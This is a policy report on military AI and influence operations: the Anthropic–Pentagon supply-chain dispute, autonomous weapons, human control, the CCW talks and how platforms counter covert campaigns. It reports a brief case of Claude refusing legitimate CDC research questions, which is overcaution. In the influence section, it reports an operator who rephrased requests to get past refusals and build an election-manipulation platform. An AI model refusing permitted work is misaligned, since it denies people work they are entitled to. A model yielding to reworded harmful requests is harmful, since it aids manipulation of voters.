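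Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that part of the evidence was Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The agency was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose staff ran into refusals in 2025. According to Lin's order, the CDC was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The episode is good evidence that safety training can obstruct legitimate government work, but it gives little reason to think that Anthropic would use training to enforce a contract against the military.

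The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before they approve it, which should reveal common refusals. Testing could miss a rare refusal, just as it could miss a wrong goal that is rarely triggered. Because other companies' models carry the same risk, it is a good reason to keep a backup for any model but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage" and should mean something equally underhand. Her reading better accounts for the fact that every major developer trains its models to refuse something. If that alone counts as manipulation, the law does little to distinguish a dangerous supplier from a stubborn one. But the majority's reading fits the words "any person", and the law still requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary for national security. Frazier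 (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the first law, but they disagreed with her about motive. They held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views. Both motives may have been present. The company's refusal came first, but Michael also complained in his memo about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

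On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

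### The Pentagon's suppliers since the break

The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract, and OpenAI agreed to supply the military instead, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). By August, officials said that nearly all the military systems that had used Claude had switched to other models and that Maven no longer used Anthropic's tools. They also said the Pentagon had recently adopted a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

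Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 requires an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the term should also apply to OpenAI, Google and xAI. At the February meeting he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was writing about a rival that had just replaced Anthropic, so his remark is weak evidence about how well the layer works.

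The Pentagon has not fully broken with Anthropic. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove the company's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it said they could wait. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, still uses Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally to test American networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the September ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

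### The argument from reliability

Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be vital to national defence. His case against supplying Claude for them now can be set out like this:

1. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person who could correct its mistakes.
2. Its software must therefore be very reliable.
3. Today's frontier models are not reliable enough.
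4. A company should not knowingly supply a product for a use that endangers soldiers and civilians.

The conclusion is that Anthropic should not supply Claude for such weapons yet. The third premise has good support from tests in which models marked ambulances as targets or gave opposite advice when asked the same question again. But reliability depends on the task. Shooting down missiles over an empty sea is easier for software than looking for gunmen in a city, and a ban on all fully autonomous weapons applies equally to both. The premise also does not define "enough". A model with a known error rate might still save lives if soldiers make more mistakes at the same task, although nobody has published a fair comparison.

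A supplier may also be poorly placed to judge. Anthropic knows how its models fail in general, but the military knows the conditions of use and has its own rules for testing autonomous weapons. Anthropic can reply that the Pentagon's AI strategy openly accepts imperfect alignment in exchange for speed, so relying on military testing is less safe.

Another objection is that the ban may draw the line in the wrong place. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, where a person makes the final decision. People also made the final decision at Minab, and they did not catch an error in the database. A model that recommends hundreds of targets to hurried officers could do more harm than an autonomous weapon in a narrow role. This suggests that Amodei's reasons also apply to some of the uses he permits, though it doesn't refute his argument.

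The argument also does little to support the ban on mass surveillance. Amodei's main worry about surveillance is that AI could combine scattered records, which the government can legally buy without a warrant, into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a more reliable model would make that worse.

### The argument from democratic authority

The government's case begins with who should decide. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that control of military operations rests with the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Hegseth made the same point by noting that Raytheon does not dictate how the military uses its missiles. In full, the argument runs:

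1. Decisions about lawful force belong to an elected government, which answers to voters, Congress and the courts.
2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses takes part of those decisions for itself.
3. Commanders who can't be sure that a tool will work may lose lives or battles.
4. The government should therefore buy AI only from suppliers that accept all lawful uses.

The first premise is widely accepted, and Amodei's own statement says that military decisions belong to the government. The third is also sound, particularly when an operation depends on several models. If each of five models has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing its part of the work, about one operation in ten will meet a refusal:

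1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.10

The second premise is more doubtful. If a company won't sell a product for one purpose, the government can still buy another or build its own, and Amodei offered to help it switch suppliers. It would be different if the company decided case by case. Michael says Anthropic's leaders expected, at a meeting in December 2025, that the Pentagon would call them in real time for any exception to a ban. If so, the company would have had a say in particular operations, even though it meant the exceptions as a concession. Anthropic denies ever wanting a role in operational decisions and says its two bans concerned only broad areas of use.

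The comparison with Raytheon supports both sides. Missile makers don't choose targets, but they do state the limits within which their product works, and Amodei presented the ban on autonomous weapons as such a limit. However, a stored missile keeps the behaviour it had when the army bought it, while each new version of Claude may refuse different things.

The conclusion also doesn't justify everything the government did. It supports buying from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but not punishing a supplier that declines. The government's best reply is that Claude might still reach the military inside other contractors' products. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. These are reasons to make contractors disclose which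 models they use and to keep Claude out of critical systems, but not to forbid them all business with Anthropic, as Hegseth first ordered. Michael told the Times in May that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely so heavily on one producer, a problem that more suppliers would solve.

Limiting AI to "lawful" uses is also weak protection if the law is out of date or officials interpret it loosely. But the democratic remedy for that is for Congress to change the law. A company's ban protects people only until the government finds a supplier that allows the banned use, as it did within days.

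CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) argues that armed forces need rules for AI because they want weapons that work as intended, and that bureaucracy slows AI adoption more than ethics policies do. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency proposes testing and approving each model for a specific use. Claude might then be approved for summarising intercepts but not for choosing targets, and any refusal to summarise an intercept would count as an error. Developers and militaries could both accept the test results on autonomous weapons, where their disagreement is partly about facts, but accuracy tests could not settle whether the government should be able to track its own citizens.

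## What human control means and what states require

Almost every government that discusses military AI promises to keep people in control of it, but the arrangements they promise differ widely. Human control is a person's ability to understand, approve and stop a use of force in time. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to exclude arrangements in which someone merely presses a button whenever a light comes on. The American directive on autonomous weapons instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

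In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University treats "appropriate" human judgment and "meaningful" human control as equivalent, because both require people to know a system's limits through testing and training. But the two differ after launch. A commander who studies the area and the test results, then launches a munition that nobody can recall, has exercised judgment over the use of force but has no control over the weapon in flight. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum, and American officials told the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. "Meaningful" is vague too, but it implies that a person can be present without having any real control.

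### Time, information, understanding and the power to refuse

Either phrase is easier to check when broken into conditions. The person needs enough time to decide, current information about the target and its surroundings, an understanding of what the system can and cannot do, and a real power to refuse. Having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. For example, extra time does not help an officer whose only photograph of the target is ten years old.

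Suppose an officer has 90 seconds to approve a target from a ranked list. The screen shows a database entry and a small picture, and the officer wrongly believes that the software has checked the entry's age. The officer can refuse, but if refusing requires a written explanation and approving takes one click, most people in a hurry will approve. If the officer approves 1,000 targets out of 1,000, we still can't tell whether the officer had control, because the list may have been excellent. A better measure is the one used at airports, where software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to test the screeners. If a military staff put 20 outdated targets into a practice list and its officers caught only four, their approval would be a poor safeguard against old data.

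The operators of a drone without a radio link, such as the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, may have days to plan, but they cannot intervene after launch, even if they learn something new during the flight. They can reduce this problem by shortening the flight, narrowing the search area and listing fewer kinds of target. A pilot who marks one truck on the screen ten seconds before jamming breaks the link has far more control than one who sends a drone to look for trucks in a city.

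The Harpy, an Israeli munition first sold in the 1990s, does not need image recognition. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal of a kind stored in its memory, then dives at the source. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre compares it with the American HARM missile, which also homes in on radars but flies for only about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours. Suppose that in any given minute there is a 1 in 500 chance of a change that would make the commander call off the attack, such as a refugee convoy stopping beside the radar:

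HARM: 1 − 0.998^4.5 ≈ 0.01
Harpy: 1 − 0.998^150 ≈ 0.26

The commander's information would be out of date in about 1 percent of HARM attacks and 26 percent of Harpy attacks. But a Harpy is easy to understand, because a radar signal is a much simpler cue than a photograph. A commander could know enough before launch to be confident about what it would hit over an empty sea, but this would be much harder over a city. Human control therefore depends on how people use a weapon as well as how engineers build it.

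The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. Unlike a radar, the bus may stop being a lawful target during a weapon's long search.

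### What existing law asks of a decision-support system

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, though most lawyers think its core rules on attacks bind every state. The rules apply to the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks, not to the software they use, though software can make compliance easier or harder.

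Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. If they doubt whether the enemy is using a school or a house for military purposes, they must presume that it is not. A decision-support system therefore needs to show users when a classification is uncertain. Software that shows only an image recogniser's top score hides this uncertainty, and the law sets no percentage above which a score is good enough. Soldiers who surrender are protected immediately, so a correct classification can become wrong within seconds.

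Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose that analysts think a building has a 90 percent chance of being an empty store and a 10 percent chance of being a school with 100 children inside, all of whom a strike would kill:

expected deaths = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

A program that displayed only the most likely use of the building would estimate the harm at zero. With that much doubt about a school, the attackers should first look again, but the example shows why a system has to report unlikely possibilities as well as likely ones. Software can help to estimate the harm, but the military advantage depends on what the operation is trying to achieve, so any number assigned to it would only express somebody's judgement.

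Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must cancel the attack if they find it is not military. A system can support this by showing the date and origin of each piece of evidence, marking contradictions and relaying a cancellation quickly. What is feasible depends partly on the time available, so the law requires more checking from planners who choose the date of an attack.

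The protocol also requires its members to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A program that only recommends targets is not obviously a weapon, so a state might adopt one without a legal review, even if it influenced many strikes. It is also unclear when a retrained network counts as new. France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the unresolved issues in the Geneva talks, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

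### The text agreed in September 2026

States hold talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. On 5 September, after three years of work, their group of experts adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible agreement. The elements include a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability.

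The definition is broader than it may seem. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that it depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. On this reading, a Patriot battery would seem to count because it has an automatic mode, even if its crew had switched to semi-automatic. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have picked, such as one enemy formation, and a category of targets from which the system makes its own choice. A Harpy searching for any radar on its list would fall within the definition.

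GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By July 2026 the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC urged states to keep these requirements. The final version left them out. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it also dropped references to design and development, removed ethical considerations, and narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental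 changes at the last minute, but did not name those delegations.

Without traceability, investigators may be unable to tell whether a weapon misrecognised its target or correctly followed a bad instruction. The drafters kept part of the idea. In den Bosch said the risk measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. But Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Türkiye put on record that the words "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. States can therefore all accept the phrase and still disagree about what it requires.

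### The November conference and the votes in New York

The parties met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on new rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and on the final night negotiators argued over a few words until after four in the morning (Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

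The result was a two-year mandate for the experts to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because the group must now draft an instrument for the first time, not just elements of one, but the states that opposed binding rules in November can block them again in 2028.

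The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed a similar resolution in December 2024. The resolutions are not binding, so a government gives up little by voting yes. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had explicitly supported starting negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 make up 55 percent of the parties, which would be enough under majority voting but has no formal effect under consensus.

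The United States and China have reached a narrower agreement on nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should maintain control over the decision to use them. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement has no means of verification, and it covers only the decision, not the warnings or advice that inform it.

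### The case for a treaty and the case against

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law depends on knowledge that users of autonomous weapons may lack. The law requires people to judge each particular attack, but Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, but the law does not specify how much uncertainty makes an attack indiscriminate. A treaty could address this by limiting duration, area and type of target. The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

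In den Bosch told Reuters in March, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some states also want new rules because the law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. If a drone hits a bus, the programmer, the buyer and the commander may each have acted reasonably. This argument is weaker than it first appears, because a state remains responsible for what its armed forces do with any weapon, and an ordinary missile with a faulty fin can also kill people without anyone having committed a crime. Autonomy makes such cases more likely, though, and a treaty could reduce the problem by assigning duties to named roles in advance.

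Russia holds that existing law fully applies and that nobody has given convincing reasons for more restrictions. Its delegate also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. That is possible, and the UN General Assembly accepted in its previous resolution that new technologies might help protect civilians in certain circumstances. A total ban would prevent armies from using a system that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. This is a good reason to include exceptions or a review date in a treaty, but it does not justify having no rules until somebody has proved the benefit.

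Verification is a more serious difficulty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a short software update may be the only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that does not. Supporters can point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which works without inspections, but armies gave up little when they renounced those lasers. A drone that keeps working under jamming is very valuable to them.

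Opponents also doubt that a treaty without the leading military powers would achieve much. Some observers suggest moving negotiations out of the CCW, which requires consensus, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. That ban reduced the production and trade of mines even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. But in 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states announced that they would leave it because they feared Russia. The states most likely to fight may therefore also abandon a treaty on autonomous weapons.

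A treaty that set limits on time, area and target type still seems worth having, because it would give engineers, buyers and courts a common standard, but it would address only part of the problem. People approved the Minab strike and reportedly approved those based on Lavender's lists, so the systems involved would not have counted as autonomous weapons. Stricter rules for autonomous weapons might encourage armies to add a person who approves everything, unless states also define what that person must be able to do.

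### American policy

The United States has detailed rules for autonomous weapons but too few people to apply them. The current directive, DoDD 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in January 2023, calls for tests in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. It also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or get more input from the operator.

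In the United States, senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Around the time the policy was revised in 2023, the outlet reported that the Pentagon had earlier said no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Outsiders could not tell whether this was because no weapon had qualified or because officials had granted waivers. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify congressional committees within 30 days of each waiver and give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to a summary of the law in AGORA, a database of AI policy.

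The directive is due to change again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that requires the Pentagon to update it and to adopt AI faster (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego (2026)). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update.

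In the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). This is probably right for some uses. A translation program that arrives a year early can help thousands of soldiers, and most of its errors will be easy to correct. But the ranking covers all military AI, including software that recommends targets. The strategy's measures of success are the speed and extent of adoption, so an office judged by them has little reason to delay a system because of a rare but serious fault.

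In October 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, published a review of how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 actions it had planned. A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so the results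 may not hold for the rest. The staffing figures are more reliable because they cover the whole office.

Independent testing has lost staff too. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut from 126 civilian posts to 30, though the number later partly recovered (Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). In December 2025 the GAO found that the policies for most major weapons did not reflect modern methods, such as repeated testing on digital models, which might allow fewer testers to do the work. Users are the people most likely to notice that a screen's design encourages overreliance, but the Navy rejected a recommendation to make its test plans include their continuing input, saying that its policy already covered this (MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*).

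Pending defence bills in Congress would make the Pentagon hand over its report on Minab. The report could provide evidence for better rules, but handing it over would not by itself change how commanders use AI. The GAO has also asked lawmakers to order the Pentagon to define who is responsible for its AI work. Senator Jack Reed has called for clearer limits on military AI.

### China, Russia, Israel, Ukraine and the United Kingdom

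China supports further rules within the CCW, but it has proposed a very narrow definition of the weapons they would cover. In 2018 it listed five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it can learn beyond what people expect. A drone that its operator can switch off would not meet this definition. China could therefore support a ban on weapons that do meet it without giving up anything it is known to be building.

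Russia says that human control is essential but that each state should decide what form it takes. Russia could then say that choosing a gas station as the target before launch counted as human control over the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. But a gas station is normally a civilian object, so unless it was serving the military, the attack was unlawful under existing rules, however the drone was guided. Israel, which makes the Harpy, opposed binding rules in November and voted against the October resolution.

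Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets, yet a Ukrainian account of The Guardian's reporting lists Ukraine among the states that support or would accept a new protocol. The testing is compatible with that stance if the protocol restricts such weapons instead of banning them all.

The United Kingdom welcomed the September text and wants the work to stay within the CCW, but it did not call for a binding treaty at the preparatory meeting. Its 2022 policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the UK defence officials responsible for ethical AI, refers to a further directive on making military AI dependable. Such national rules can cover decision-support systems, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out, but each government interprets its own rules, usually in secret.

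### Matching measures to failures

No single safeguard addresses every kind of unintended behaviour. For example, a person who approves each strike may notice that the system has misidentified a truck, but probably not that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

| Behaviour | Most direct measures | What tests can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misrecognition | Tests in realistic conditions; limits on area, duration and target types | New decoys and changes after retraining |
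| Overreliance | More reviewers and time; planted errors | The pressure of a real campaign |
| Fabrication | Links to sources; a check of the original evidence before any use of force | Rare inventions on unfamiliar subjects |
| Misalignment | Limited access; monitoring after deployment | Goals that look harmless in every test scenario |
| Escalation | Human approval above a set level of force | The behaviour of the other side's system |

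The law of armed conflict provides almost no protection against a public chatbot that repeats propaganda, because answering a question is not an attack.

Even for misrecognition, where testing is most straightforward, the numbers are demanding. Suppose that an army wants 95 percent confidence that its software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 times. It would need about 3,000 trials in a row without an error:

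0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

If engineers retrain the network every two weeks to keep up with enemy camouflage and repeat the whole test each time, they need 78,000 trials a year. They can run most of these on stored or simulated pictures, but the results apply only to conditions like those in the pictures. According to a United Nations transcript, delegates at the September talks asked for simulations that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. France later said that the agreed text left out the technical details of testing, among other subjects.

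Monitoring after deployment can reveal changes that the original tests did not cover, if someone records the errors and has the authority to suspend the system. Every week, an army could check a random sample of its software's classifications against later evidence, including those of targets it decided not to attack. If it checked only the strikes that drew complaints, it would miss most of the errors in places that journalists and investigators could not reach.

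## How platforms, AI companies and governments respond to influence campaigns

Covert influence campaigns, like propaganda in chatbots, fall largely outside the law of armed conflict. Social media platforms, AI companies and governments have therefore developed their own responses, which all depend on someone first finding the campaign.

### How investigators find an operation

A single fake account can look ordinary, so investigators search for links between accounts. A platform can see each account's internet address, device and login times, and who pays for its advertisements. Outside researchers can't see this data, but they can compare public posts across many platforms and look up where websites are registered and hosted.

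Anthropic found that LKM Company, a French agency, had registered its fake news sites within a ten-week period, and that most of the accounts promoting them were created in June and July 2025. The sites shared hosting, and on 11 September they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

One clue is rarely enough. Honest news sites also publish similar articles within minutes if they use the same news agency, and thousands of unrelated sites share a hosting company. Clues are much stronger in combination:

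odds of common control = odds before the clues × strength of clue 1 × strength of clue 2

The strength of a clue is how many times more often it occurs between sites with the same owner than between unrelated ones. Suppose that the odds of two sites having the same owner start at 1 to 1,000, that simultaneous publication has a strength of 200, and that a shared private server has a strength of 50:

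(1 ÷ 1,000) × 200 × 50 = 10

The odds are now ten to one that the sites have the same owner. The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. These clues may not be, because two small newspapers that rent the same publishing service may share both a server and a timetable.

Coordinated activity can also expose fake accounts. In the Chinese "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, several X accounts quoted the same post by a stranger within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the post and found that all were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

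An AI company can see the operator's instructions, which platforms cannot. These may reveal the intended audience, the client and the operator's own language before anything has appeared online. The Chinese operators who posed as Americans worried about data centres had ChatGPT edit work reports that explained how they kept their Facebook accounts separate to avoid detection. But the company's investigators have to search for matching posts to find out where the text went. Many cases begin with a tip. Anthropic found the radio operation in the Central African Republic after researchers at All Eyes on Wagner contacted it, and Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) credits leads from Meta and the Atlantic Council's research lab.

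Finding an influence network is easier than establishing who ordered it. Renée DiResta, who analysed such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, notes that a platform might conclude from technical data that a network operates from China but still not know whether the government directs it (DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*).

### Why the rules target deception

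Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes networks for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning that their operators work together under false identities to mislead people. The rule applies regardless of what they post, partly because much of the content is true or a matter of opinion. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Kremlin envoy. A ban on falsehoods would have missed this network. It would also have caught many people who repeat a false story in good faith. Schroeder and colleagues add that a rule about behaviour lets platforms avoid deciding what is true.

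The rule is harder to apply to real people, because genuine campaigners also coordinate their posts, and an influencer who secretly takes money to praise a candidate still uses a real name.

AI-written text weakens one of the traditional clues, because a language model can express the same message in many ways. In the example of the two websites, if varied wording and timing cut the strength of the first clue from 200 to 2, the odds would be ten to one against common ownership. The shared server, payment records and login data would still be available as evidence, because changing the text does not hide them.

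Every network in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI in some form, and Meta says it found them through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. This is good evidence that AI alone does not hide a network, but the report covers only networks Meta caught, so it cannot show what share Meta finds. A fairer test is to plant fake activity and measure how much stays up. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre accredited by NATO, bought fake comments on advertisements. TikTok blocked all of them, while about 21 percent of the order appeared on YouTube and 25 percent on X. Instagram ended up with more than three times as many as expected. Sellers of fake comments are less careful than a good intelligence service, so these figures probably overstate how well the platforms would do against one.

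### What the platforms do now, and what they have cut

Meta still investigates state campaigns and describes them in detail. Its systems block most advertisements from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that it has tracked since 2022, before anyone sees them. In January 2026 Doppelganger stopped for more than a month, then returned in March to target Hungary's election, and the organisations behind it also started several smaller campaigns. Meta concludes that disruption raises an operator's costs but rarely ends an operation. Meta also does not always act early. The Instagram accounts of one Israeli influence-for-hire network had about 248,000 followers before Meta removed the network, although some of them may have been the network's own bots.

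In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track how posts spread. In January 2025, it replaced its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users. It now publishes its threat reports twice a year instead of quarterly.

Google closed 1,763 YouTube channels linked to one Chinese network in April 2026 and another 5,090 in May. Such numbers mainly measure how fast the network replaces its channels. The Google bulletin that reports these closures also lists many campaigns about domestic politics, including several that supported Indian parties. TikTok's early reports were similar. Most of the operations it disclosed in the first months of 2024 came from the country they targeted, according to The Boston Globe (2024).

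TikTok has become more open since then. It reports covert operations separately, and NATO StratCom COE singles it out for the detail it publishes. TikTok removed 147.7 million fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025 (Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026)), though most fake accounts have nothing to do with governments.

X has cut back its efforts against influence campaigns the most. In October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought it, the company, then called Twitter, gave researchers data on six Chinese and Iranian networks. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84 percent had received no likes. DiResta writes that this cooperation collapsed within months, and that Stanford later found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them as part of influence networks. In its election rules, X no longer promises to label offending posts and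 limit their reach, and instead relies mainly on Community Notes, which users write and rate (Open Terms Archive's *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy*).

X still removes accounts in bulk. It told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million in 2024 for manipulation and spam (Cluley (2026), in *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*). In August 2026, it announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. It said about 200 of them had posted about American data centres and energy, but did not say what the rest had done. Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched for the 200 and found 59 accounts with 90 posts and no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

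Telegram publishes no comparable reports and acts mostly under legal pressure. In September 2024, a month after French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, it said it would give authorities who made a valid legal request the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules. That December, users in several EU countries lost access to the channels of some Russian state media.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube also require labels on realistic AI-made video. In 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several large platforms, which labelled only about 30 percent of them. Covert operators will not label their own videos, so enforcing the rule depends on software that can detect AI-made video.

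### Account bans by AI companies

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). Its September 2026 report describes only nine influence campaigns. OpenAI had exposed more than 40 networks by October 2025, including some involved in scams and hacking.

In one of the nine cases, an Istanbul company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. The platform combined electoral data on all 222 constituencies with about 1,000 fake X accounts, and in one request the operator asked for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Claude refused some requests, including one involving a fabricated dossier, but the operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building. Refusals can therefore slow an operator down without stopping the work, while a ban at least removes the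 account.

Banned operators may return or switch to other services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian group that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. A ban also cannot stop operators who run downloaded models, as Chinese police units reportedly did. The small models in Olejnik's experiment needed only ordinary hardware.

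The most valuable result of a ban may be the information the company publishes. The Chinese police-linked user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit, fewer than 150 of which had received over 300 shares or comments. According to OpenAI, the reports also said that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts within days of the start of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. This is useful evidence of fast enforcement, since the operators had no reason to invent their own losses. However, OpenAI has an interest in some of these cases because it depends on data centres, so outsiders should be able to check what it publishes about opponents of data centres.

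### What governments do

The broadest law is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, including those from fake accounts. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Telegram reported about 41 million users in 2024, just below the threshold.

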